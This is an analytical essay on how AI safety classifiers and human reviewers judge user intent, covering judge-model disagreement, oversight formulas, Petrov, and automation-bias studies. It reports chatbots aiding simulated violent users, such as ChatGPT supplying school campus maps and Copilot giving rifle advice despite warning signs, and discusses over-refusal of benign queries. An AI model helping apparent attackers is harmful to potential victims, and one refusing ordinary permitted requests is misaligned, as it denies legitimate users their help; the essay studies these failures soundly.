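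Three hundred of the queries asked for advice or decisions in regulated fields such as lending. Fifty of these were originals, and 250 were versions with different names, places and currencies. Another 56 queries concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The table shows each judge's verdicts on the English queries as percentages. The malicious figures were calculated by subtracting the published benign and dual-use figures from 100.

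| Judge | Advice: benign | Advice: dual-use | Advice: malicious | Violence: benign | Violence: dual-use | Violence: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 | 25 | 29 | 7 | 18 | 75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 29 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73 | 14 | 13 | 2 | 20 | 79 |
| Command A | 75 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 16 | 3 | 7 | 35 | 58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | 59 | 28 | 0 | 6 | 94 |

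Llama labelled 81 per cent of the advice queries benign and Gemma 13 per cent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 68 per cent of them. Gemini labelled queries malicious about ten times as often as GPT-4o mini. These differences don't necessarily mean that any of the models is wrong. One typical query supplies a named person's bank details and asks for an assessment of their creditworthiness, which could be ordinary office work or a misuse of someone's data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues consider Gemma's caution reasonable for such requests. They had no human labels for comparison, so their figures measure how much the models disagree but can't establish which is right.

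The judges agreed more on violence, where none called more than 7 per cent of the queries benign. But the share they called definitely malicious ranged from 58 to 94 per cent, which matters to a company that treats "unclear" and "malicious" differently. The sample is small, at 56 queries, and most of these judges are small or older models. Stronger ones may agree more often.

Llama Guard 4, a dedicated safety classifier from Meta, also gave different verdicts depending on the language. It rated 64 per cent of the advice queries safe in English, 71 per cent in French and 30 per cent in Hindi, with Google Translate supplying the French and Hindi versions. A Hindi speaker would have received an "unsafe" verdict almost twice as often as an English speaker asking for the same thing. Some of this may come from poor translation, but real users also write clumsily in languages they are still learning.

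### When the user gives signs of violence

In an investigation from early 2026, staff of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN's investigations unit posed as users interested in violence and gave ten popular chatbots much more evidence of intent than a single ambiguous question. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, they based their scenarios on real attacks in the United States and the European Union, including school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and bombings. They planted clues such as racist remarks and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture hostile to women.

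Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time, and only Claude regularly tried to talk the user out of it, in 76 per cent of responses. ChatGPT supplied campus maps of a high school to a user interested in school violence.

One reply from Microsoft's Copilot opened with "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice about rifles. The warning signs had evidently changed the reply's wording but not its substance. Copilot went wrong after detecting the relevant evidence, as did the classifier that correctly described a prompt's harmless purpose and then labelled the prompt harmful. The overall percentages don't distinguish these failures from failures to detect the evidence.

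The CCDH investigation used researchers and journalists who planned no attack, so it measured how chatbots respond to planted signs of intent, which a real attacker might leave out. Security Management's account also mentions no comparison group of users who asked the same questions for innocent reasons. Without one, a chatbot that refused every question about maps or rifles would have scored best, even though it would also have refused hunters. OpenSafeIntent guards against this by including benign versions of each task, but its prompts are more artificial. Still, these limits do not easily explain the results of the lowest-scoring chatbots, because a user who makes violent remarks and then asks about targets has supplied the kind of context that distinguishes him from a hunter.

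The percentages apply to the early 2026 versions of the chatbots. The magazine names the products but not the underlying models, which companies replace often. By 14 May, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT to handle conversations in which signs of danger accumulate, so the ChatGPT result in particular applies to an earlier version.

### Danger that shows only over time

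For this retraining, OpenAI worked with psychiatrists and psychologists, including experts in forensic psychology, on when ChatGPT should write a safety summary, how much of the past to include and how long the summary should affect replies.

The company tested the changes on conversations written to imitate high-risk situations and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent for suicide or self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. When the signs were spread across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 per cent on suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent on harm to others.

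These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, which OpenAI did not give. A 16 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 50 safe responses in 100 to 58, or from 80 to about 93. The company also wrote the test conversations, so they contained intent for ChatGPT to find. To check for side effects, it compared everyday chats with and without the summaries and found no meaningful difference in users' preference. But everyday chats are an easy check, because the harmless people most at risk of a false alarm have conversations that look bad, such as crime writers and people who vent their anger. OpenAI published no false-alarm rate for them.

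In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could distort every later reply that draws on it, and the user may not know the summary exists.

Outside evidence on related OpenAI systems is less favourable. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* mentions an October 2026 report by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on teenagers' accounts. This finding concerns alerts rather than replies, and mostly danger to the user rather than to others, but sending an alert also depends on recognising a warning sign in time.

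### Judging the answer instead of the user

The main alternative to judging intent is to judge what an answer would enable, whoever receives it, as OpenAI's safe-completions training does. This suits cases where people with different intentions send the same words, because the system only has to choose one answer for all of them.

Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 senders of a message. As an invented example, suppose one of them would misuse the answer. A full answer is worth 1 unit to each of the other 999 but does 5,000 units of harm when misused, so answering everyone in full loses about 4,000 units. Refusing everyone gains nothing. A partial answer that leaves out the operational detail might be worth 0.6 units to each harmless sender and do only 50 units of harm, for a net gain of about 549. The system still needs a rough estimate of how many senders would misuse the answer.

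Yuan and colleagues report that safe-completions training made models safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful overall, and that the remaining failures were less severe. Their controlled experiments are stronger evidence than their comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3, since those two models differ in much besides safety training.

Other researchers have adopted the idea while keeping refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that treats safety as a matter of the output, and says that training centred on refusal "can remain shallow and brittle". It presents a method that adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. The method preserves the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers, and tries to make the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

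A rule that applies only to answers can also fail, because a user can collect the pieces of a dangerous plan through several harmless-looking questions whose answers each pass. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to catch such patterns by taking the user's apparent intent into account again.

The limits that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 mix the two approaches. For all users, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even when the information is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack, including the weapons and how the attacker obtained them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* quotes the company's concern that such comparisons could "amplify an attacker's notoriety". People can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning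 signs. These limits apply whatever the reason for asking, so a historian gets the same reduced answer as an admirer of the killer. They probably do more to keep ChatGPT from helping to glorify attackers than to keep facts from determined admirers, who can look elsewhere.

Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems, "even when there's no sign of violent intent", Engadget reports. OpenAI doesn't have to guess a user's purpose to apply this rule, but it does have to guess the age of anyone who hasn't proved it. The warier answers after warning signs and the automatic ending of chats, both in the same announcement, still depend on judging the user's intent. Bot Mutiny notes that the announcement does not define a warning sign.

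### What this leaves for the reviewer

If ChatGPT gives every user the same limited answer, nobody has to decide whether a particular novelist deserved a fuller one. A slow review also does less damage, because a dangerous user doesn't have the operational detail while the case is waiting.

The approach also removes a clue about the user's intent. When o3 refused a request because of the intent it implied, the refusal recorded a judgement about the user, however crude. Giving everyone the same partial answer leaves no such record, so the company depends more on separate classifiers to flag users for review, with the errors and disagreements that Ferrao's and Vishnubhotla's teams measured.

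The decision to ban or refer someone for planning violence still depends on what the person means to do. In the messages that led to her arrest in September, the Florida woman said what she would do and what she owned, rather than asking for help. Limiting what Claude may answer doesn't affect messages like those, and Anthropic's reviewers still had to decide whether she meant them.

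## Why does a human final check depend on the reviewer's doubt?

Anthropic's reviewers agreed with the software about the Florida woman, so the police heard about her as they would have if every flag had gone straight to them. The reviewers could have changed what happened to her only by disagreeing with the software.

Human review corrects a machine's judgement only when the reviewer overrides it. A reviewer who upholds every flag adds a delay and a salary without changing any decisions. To override a flag for good reason, the reviewer has to doubt it, which means treating it as possibly wrong and testing it against the conversation. Review is therefore an effective safeguard only to the extent that reviewers are willing and able to doubt well.

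Reviewers who don't doubt a verdict can still judge how urgent a case is or gather what the police will need, but this only improves how the company handles the verdict and doesn't correct it. A reviewer could also disagree with a machine without doubting it, by reading the conversation without knowing the machine's verdict. That is difficult when reviewers see only flagged conversations, because they know a system has marked each one as suspicious. A company could hide the verdict by mixing in unflagged conversations, but then strangers would read more people's private chats.

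### Readiness and ability

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows an AI's recommendations from how well that person tells good recommendations from bad ones. An example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much telling them apart matters. Suppose an AI is right in two cases out of three, and a person follows it in two cases out of three. If the person overrides only the wrong recommendations, all the final decisions are correct. If the person doubts the AI just as often but overrides only correct recommendations, a third of the final decisions are correct.

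*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Some people avoid over-reliance only by under-relying more. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes an art task in which an AI gave non-experts misleading advice on five trials and correct advice on 19. Participants who did better when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct, with a correlation of −0.42, probably because some of them were sceptical of all the advice rather than good at spotting the bad advice. Five misleading trials per person is few, and an art task is very different from reviewing threats of violence, but a company that simply told its reviewers to be more sceptical might well find that they caught more of the AI's mistakes and also rejected more of its correct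 judgements.

### The override formula

Suppose a machine gives one of two verdicts, "dangerous" or "harmless", and is right with probability a. A reviewer overturns wrong verdicts with probability w and right ones with probability r. With only two possible verdicts, overturning a wrong one always produces a right one, so:

accuracy after review = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

Let a be the share of AI verdicts that are right, r the share of right verdicts that the reviewer overturns, and w the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects. Accuracy after review is then a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w, a change of (1 − a)w − ar. Review therefore improves accuracy only if w/r is greater than a/(1 − a), the number of right verdicts for every wrong one.

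The table shows the results when a reviewer checks 1,000 verdicts from machines of different quality. The reviewer catches half of a machine's mistakes (w = 0.5) and wrongly overturns one correct verdict in fifty (r = 0.02), so w/r is 25.

| Machine's accuracy (a) | Mistakes corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Accuracy after review | w/r needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 250 | 10 | 0.740 | 1 |
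| 0.90 | 50 | 18 | 0.932 | 9 |
| 0.96 | 20 | 19 | 0.961 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 20 | 0.975 | 99 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but raises the accuracy of the 90 per cent machine and lowers that of the 99 per cent machine. In 1,000 verdicts from the better machine, there are only 10 mistakes to correct, and a reviewer who overturns one right verdict in fifty spoils about 20. Even if the reviewer caught every mistake, accuracy would fall to 0.980. A reviewer who caught half the mistakes would have to overturn no more than about one right verdict in 200 to avoid lowering accuracy.

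*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses equivalent accounting for methods that replace the majority answer of several AI runs. The change in accuracy is the override rate multiplied by the difference between the share of overrides that fix a mistake and the share that create one. In the table, the reviewer overrides 68 of 1,000 verdicts from the 90 per cent machine, and about three-quarters of those overrides are right. With the 99 per cent machine, the reviewer overrides only about 25, and four in five are wrong. To know whether its reviewers help, a company therefore has to find out how many of their overrides were correct, which is difficult when it seldom learns what the users intended.

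The formula also treats w as fixed, which overstates how well people review a very accurate machine. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on limiting how much AI output people have to review, Naito (2026) points out that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of those that remain. If so, w falls as a rises, and review stops helping at a lower value of a than the table suggests.

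### Accuracy on the cases the reviewer sees

In the formula, a is the machine's accuracy on the verdicts that reach the reviewer, which can be very different from its accuracy on all users. The system in the earlier example of a million users is right about 99 per cent of them. But it sends the reviewer 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so a is less than 0.01 within the review queue. When so many flags are wrong, a reviewer's doubt can correct many errors.

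The reviewer in that example, who wrongly dismisses one real threat in ten, still judges 98.9 per cent of the flags correctly. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would score slightly higher, at 99.1 per cent, but would miss all 95 dangerous people. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed attacker and an unnecessary police visit, so it can't show whether the review was worthwhile.

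### Weighing the two errors

Let F be the harm done by a false alarm and M the harm done by a miss. Every verdict in a queue of flags is "dangerous", so overturning a wrong one prevents a false alarm and overturning a right one causes a miss. Review reduces total harm only if:

w/r > [a/(1 − a)] × (M/F)

If the two errors are equally harmful, this is the same condition as before. In the queue where 90 per cent of flags are right, the reviewer prevents 50 false alarms and causes 18 misses for every 1,000 flags. Accuracy rises, but the company would do less harm by acting on every flag if a miss is more than about 2.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. When 99 per cent of flags are right, the same reviewer prevents five false alarms and causes about 20 misses. Accuracy falls, but the review is still worthwhile if a false alarm is more than about four times as harmful as a miss. That could be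 true where the offence is minor and the penalty is a permanent ban.

Among the million users, the reviewer prevents about 9,900 false alarms and causes between nine and ten misses. Review reduces harm unless a miss is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. It isn't obvious whether the ratio for police referrals is above or below that. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people, and some would accept 1,000 unwarranted police visits to prevent one like it. But M is the average harm from missing someone who intends an attack, and many such people give up the idea or are stopped by somebody else. A visit from armed police can also go badly wrong. The harms fall on different people, too, since a false alarm hurts the user and a miss hurts strangers.

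### Stanislav Petrov

The standard example of a person in the loop is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from a new satellite early-warning system. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), based on an interview with him, reports that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above an American missile base in Montana, which the satellite's infrared sensors registered as the heat of rocket engines.

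Petrov couldn't see the clouds. He reasoned that a real attacker wouldn't start a nuclear war with only five missiles, because the Soviet Union would still have nearly all its weapons to strike back with. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives this as his main reason, and adds that he distrusted the satellite technology and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. He also told the BBC that the alert seemed suspiciously clear, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he wasn't sure that was possible. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, and 23 minutes later no missiles had landed.

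Petrov reasoned much as a good reviewer of threats would, by asking whether someone who really meant this harm would act this way. His question was easier, because any officer could work out the military logic of a planned first strike, while people who plan shootings behave in many different ways, and some announce their plans to a chatbot. He also had radar operators watching for the same missiles with different equipment. A company's reviewer often has only the text that the classifier has already scored, so a misleading text can fool both.

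Petrov said thirty years later that he thought the odds were 50-50 and that he was never sure. At even odds, neither decision was more likely to be correct, but the possible harms were very unequal. A false report might have contributed to a nuclear war, whereas a wrong dismissal would have given Soviet leaders some minutes less warning of an attack already under way. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop*, he also didn't want to be the person who completed the planet's destruction.

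Another officer might have trusted the alarm, and Petrov thought so himself. He told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, makes the same point and concludes that having a person "notionally" in the loop isn't enough. She contrasts Petrov with the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger jet in 1988. By her account, the ship's radar and fire-control system misidentified the plane as a fighter, and the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it. She also cites two incidents in 2003 in which the US Army's highly automated Patriot air-defence system was involved in attacks on friendly forces. If she and Petrov are right, the Soviet safeguard that night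 depended on who was on duty.

MIT Sloan Management Review warns against drawing much from a "sample size of one". The public also hears about the nights when a warning system failed, but not the many when it correctly raised no alarm. One success shows that a doubting person can stop a machine's mistake, but not how often a person in Petrov's position would.

Petrov probably wasn't the final safeguard. Although the BBC reports that Soviet protocol required retaliation, at least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm after him, and Soviet forces were organised mainly to absorb an attack before striking back. Someone above him, or the ground radar, would very likely have exposed the error. His doubt may have spared his superiors a terrifying quarter of an hour rather than prevented a nuclear war. A reviewer who dismisses a flag at a chatbot company usually has no one above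 them to check the decision and no independent evidence that would expose a mistake.

### When doubt does the damage

Doubt can also let a real threat through. OpenAI's managers doubted that the Tumbler Ridge user was about to attack anyone, and they overruled alarmed staff.

Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, pairs Petrov with an imagined version of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In it, an AI monitoring the reactor notices that the operators have breached the reactor's safety limits and recommends an emergency shutdown. The supervising engineer wants to finish a test, so he has the alarms silenced. The AI has no power to shut the reactor down, and the reactor explodes. Maggetti tested the plausibility of his scenarios by asking three chatbots, which adds little, but the real operators at Chernobyl did disable automatic shutdown circuits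 before the test.

He concludes that the final say should depend on which error is worse. A person should be able to stop the machine when a false alarm would be the greater disaster, as in a nuclear warning, and the machine should be able to overrule the person when a miss would be, as in a reactor. Police referrals don't fit neatly into either case, because a referral can badly hurt an innocent user and a dismissal can lead to a stranger's death. A company could still apply the rule in part, by making it harder to dismiss a flag for a specific, armed threat than one for a violent story.

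A reviewer's doubt cannot help with users the system never flagged. In the example, better review could raise the number of dangerous people who reach the next stage from about 85 of the 100 to at most 95. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would hardly help, because the other five people are among nearly 990,000. A team that read 10,000 users' conversations would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding even one of them. Similarly, Petrov could question an alarm, but detecting a launch the satellites had missed was the radar operators' job.

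*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, treats oversight as one layer of risk management that cannot deal with every risk. Its framework counts oversight as effective only if it also reduces the risks that human intervention adds.

### Can an institution do the doubting?

One answer to the worry about the duty roster is to stop relying on reviewers to be doubtful by temperament. Maggetti discusses "institutionalised distrust", an approach to AI oversight associated with the legal scholar Johann Laux. It borrows from democratic theory, in which citizens can trust a government partly because courts, elections and the separation of powers are designed on the assumption that officials will sometimes fail. For AI, this means distrusting the overseers as well as the machine. An organisation would have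 to produce evidence that its overseers do the job, have groups make important decisions, rotate its auditors and let the people affected appeal. The EU's AI Act has a rule in this spirit for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Suppose two reviewers, each with w = 0.5 and r = 0.02, judge independently, and the company overturns a verdict only when both want to. Together they correct a quarter of the mistakes and overturn one right verdict in 2,500. By the override formula, the accuracy of the 99 per cent machine, which a single reviewer lowered, rises to 0.992. The accuracy of the 90 per cent machine rises only to 0.925, less than with a single reviewer, because the pair corrects fewer mistakes.

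In the example of the million users, requiring two independent dismissals would cut the real threats that reviewers wrongly dismiss from nine or ten to about one. It would also raise the false alarms that get through from about 100 to about 200. These figures depend on the reviewers making unrelated mistakes. Two colleagues who read the same conversation, know that the same system flagged it and talk it over beforehand will make many of the same mistakes. About a dozen people discussed the Tumbler Ridge conversations, and the outcome depended on whose opinion prevailed.

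An institution also has to give people a reason to doubt. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, who showed that as the AI improves, it gets more expensive to keep people checking by paying them for accurate results. Careful checking hardly changes the result when the AI is nearly always right, so the bonus for it has to grow. The paper proposes "sentinel" tasks, which check the person's own effort, so that the reward for being careful no longer depends on how often the AI fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers with cases known to be wrong and, where managers measure throughput, making sure that overriding the AI doesn't hurt reviewers' careers. However, if reviewers see many more wrong flags in training than at work, they may learn to overturn too many, which raises r along with w.

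Reviewers can also lose the ability to doubt through lack of practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill, h = γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures and γ is how fast their skill fades when they leave the work to the AI. If φ and γ are equal, people must handle about 91 per cent of cases themselves when the AI fails one time in ten, and 99 per cent when it fails one time in a hundred. A company that uses AI to save reviewers' time would be unlikely to accept either figure. The model assumes that people learn only from failures. If they also learn something from checking correct verdicts, the required share is lower, although it still rises as the AI improves.

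### Can the machine report its own uncertainty?

If a system gave reviewers its confidence in each verdict, they could focus their doubt on the least certain ones. Maggetti would require this for nuclear warning systems, with confidence ranges and sources attached to every alert. Reviewers could then apply the formula to each verdict. A reviewer whose w/r is 25 improves verdicts that are less than about 96 per cent likely to be right and should leave the rest alone.

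The rule works only if the machine's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that verdicts it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten. The Soviet system gave its highest rating to an attack that wasn't happening, so a reviewer who followed the rule in Petrov's place would have reported five missiles.

Showing users an AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that, in one task, people recovered best from the AI's errors when they saw its predicted probabilities and worst when they saw explanations written by a language model, though the differences weren't statistically significant. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage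 points on the questions the model had got right. On those it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. People who know that an AI is unsure still need another way to work out the answer.

Even a perfectly calibrated score for intent can't help a reviewer tell a hunter from a would-be murderer if both type the same question, because they get the same score.

### Accountability and the moral crumple zone

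Someone might want a person to make the final decision even if that person doesn't make it more accurate. A person can explain the decision to the user, reconsider it on appeal and answer for it in court. Being reported to the police is also serious, and many people would feel owed a human decision. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) makes the related case that distrust is a crucial part of using AI in a way that respects human autonomy.

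On this view, a reviewer provides more than accuracy, and the override formula shows how many extra mistakes come with the other benefits. In the example with the 99 per cent machine, keeping the reviewer adds about 15 mistakes per 1,000 verdicts. A society could reasonably accept that for decisions about a person's liberty, though it would be harder to justify to the people those mistakes affect.

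Human review is useful only if the reviewer can answer for the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for this. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer who approves flags too quickly to understand them meets neither condition, even if they sign the form.

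A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human in the loop who, in Naito's summary, absorbs the responsibility for a failure without having had meaningful control. Petrov came close to being one even though he was right. Forden and colleagues report that he believed investigators tried to make him a scapegoat, blaming human error to avoid admitting that the Soviet Union had rushed flawed equipment into service. He received an official reprimand for mistakes in his logbook.

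A company's reviewers have some of the same exposure. They don't choose the classifier, the threshold for a flag or the test for a referral, and OpenAI limits what they can see. So far, the blame for Tumbler Ridge has fallen mostly on those in control, since British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive. But the public does seem inclined to blame the human who works with a machine. Maggetti cites experiments in which people placed extra blame on judges for mistaken sentences when the judges had used AI advice, even though the judges had made the decisions themselves.

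Blame can also weaken the doubt that justified having a reviewer. A reviewer who upholds a false flag can point to the system that raised it, but one who dismisses a true flag has only their own judgement to point to, and if someone dies, the victim's family may question that judgement in court. A reviewer who understands this has good reason to uphold flags they don't believe.

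## Do reviewers question an automated judgement when they should?

A reviewer might uphold a false flag because they fear blame or because they believe the flag too easily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, where a pilot often has both a computer's advice and instruments that could contradict it.

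Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong automated advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't point it out. A reviewer who upholds a false flag because the system raised it makes a commission error. Reviewers rarely see unflagged conversations, but they could still make omission errors inside a flagged one. For example, a reviewer might deal with a teenager's flagged remarks about suicide but miss an unflagged line about classmates he wants to hurt.

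### Limited attention

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both errors with a simple flight simulator. Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, a panel that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always accurate.

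Skitka writes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, that the aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and recommended the wrong action on another six. Students with the aid failed to respond to 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent of the same events for students without it. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong recommendations, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Only one student never made this error, and nearly a quarter made it all six times.

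Too much trust in the aid doesn't explain this, because the students underestimated it. They guessed that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. They could have checked it by looking at a gauge, but the joystick task never stopped and took most of their attention. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka's team argued that most people choose whatever takes the least mental effort. The team also thought that people may make less effort when they share a task with a computer, as they do when they share one with other people, and may treat the computer as an authority.

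The aid still helped overall. The abstract of the 1999 paper stresses that the unaided students did better, which was true of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.7 correct responses and the unaided students 83.7. Anyone who obeyed the aid every time would have scored 88, so the aided students' own judgement added less than one correct response in 100.

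Skitka's first experiment didn't vary the workload, so it can't show how much the joystick task contributed. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that mental load worsens automation bias but that the bias also appears when people have only one task. Giving reviewers a quiet room and one conversation at a time would probably reduce the bias without removing it.

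### Trust earned by past accuracy

People have a reason to stop checking a machine that has been right so far. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) created this situation in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

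Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Inexperienced radiologists were also more easily swayed by suggestions that were too high, the closest equivalent to a false flag.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that its figures from this experiment cannot be applied directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to simulated advice, not a product in use. The error rate was also high, at 12 wrong suggestions in 40. The radiologists might be expected to notice this and become more wary, which makes the size of the effect more striking.

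*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that more closely parallels false flags. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to bulging arteries that weren't there. The least experienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false markings and 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune to automation bias, especially since the experts in Dratsch's study were not.

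People may also lose their wariness quickly after a machine's mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent produced correct code in two tasks. In two others, it produced an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it produced a "silent defect", an error that passed the checks. The experimenters had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

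Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the team had a result. They fixed 12 of the 24 that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Six people produced those 11 results, so the team treats the difference as suggestive. It fits what one person said in the team's earlier interviews about AI use: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

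### Checking without testing

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they had done more to check the code than run the compulsory checks. In 23 of those cases they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They misread that evidence in five cases, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

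In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again might not have revealed this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. A reviewer can do the equivalent by looking for something that would probably be in the conversation if the user were planning an attack, but not if the user were writing a novel. Rereading the sentences that set off the flag is more like rerunning the example.

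Participants were also poor judges of whether they had checked enough. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparisons within the same person. People who fixed one silent defect and missed another generally said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they fixed. They also spent longer on the defects they fixed, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, and went longer without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A company that measured its reviewers by their confidence or visible activity would learn little about how well they check.

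### The order in which people see the evidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. It can reinforce automation bias when a person sees the machine's answer before investigating, because they then start out believing that the answer is probably right. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two studies, each with a different method for helping people judge an AI's answers. They told participants that the AI was usually, but not always, correct.

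In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four difficult two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants wrote down their own answer, questioned the chatbot GPT-3.5, and could then change their minds. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. To make people consider both sides, half the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

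Participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after questioning the chatbot, but the chatbot alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants corrected 72 of its 192 wrong answers. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot gave the right answer when questioned. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Judging by the overall accuracy, they also abandoned about 100 of its 576 right answers. Participants who had read both arguments did better when the chatbot was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

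The second study gave people far more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom at least $840 each to answer 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, or some 16 hours per person. Participants first estimated the answer, then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75 per cent of the time, and then did their research. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to test its answer.

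Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and those without it 74 per cent, and neither group beat GPT-4 by checking it. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have grown surer of the conclusion each time they confirmed any part of the reasoning. A reviewer of a flagged conversation could likewise grow surer that a user means to attack a school after confirming only that the user owns a gun and mentioned the school.

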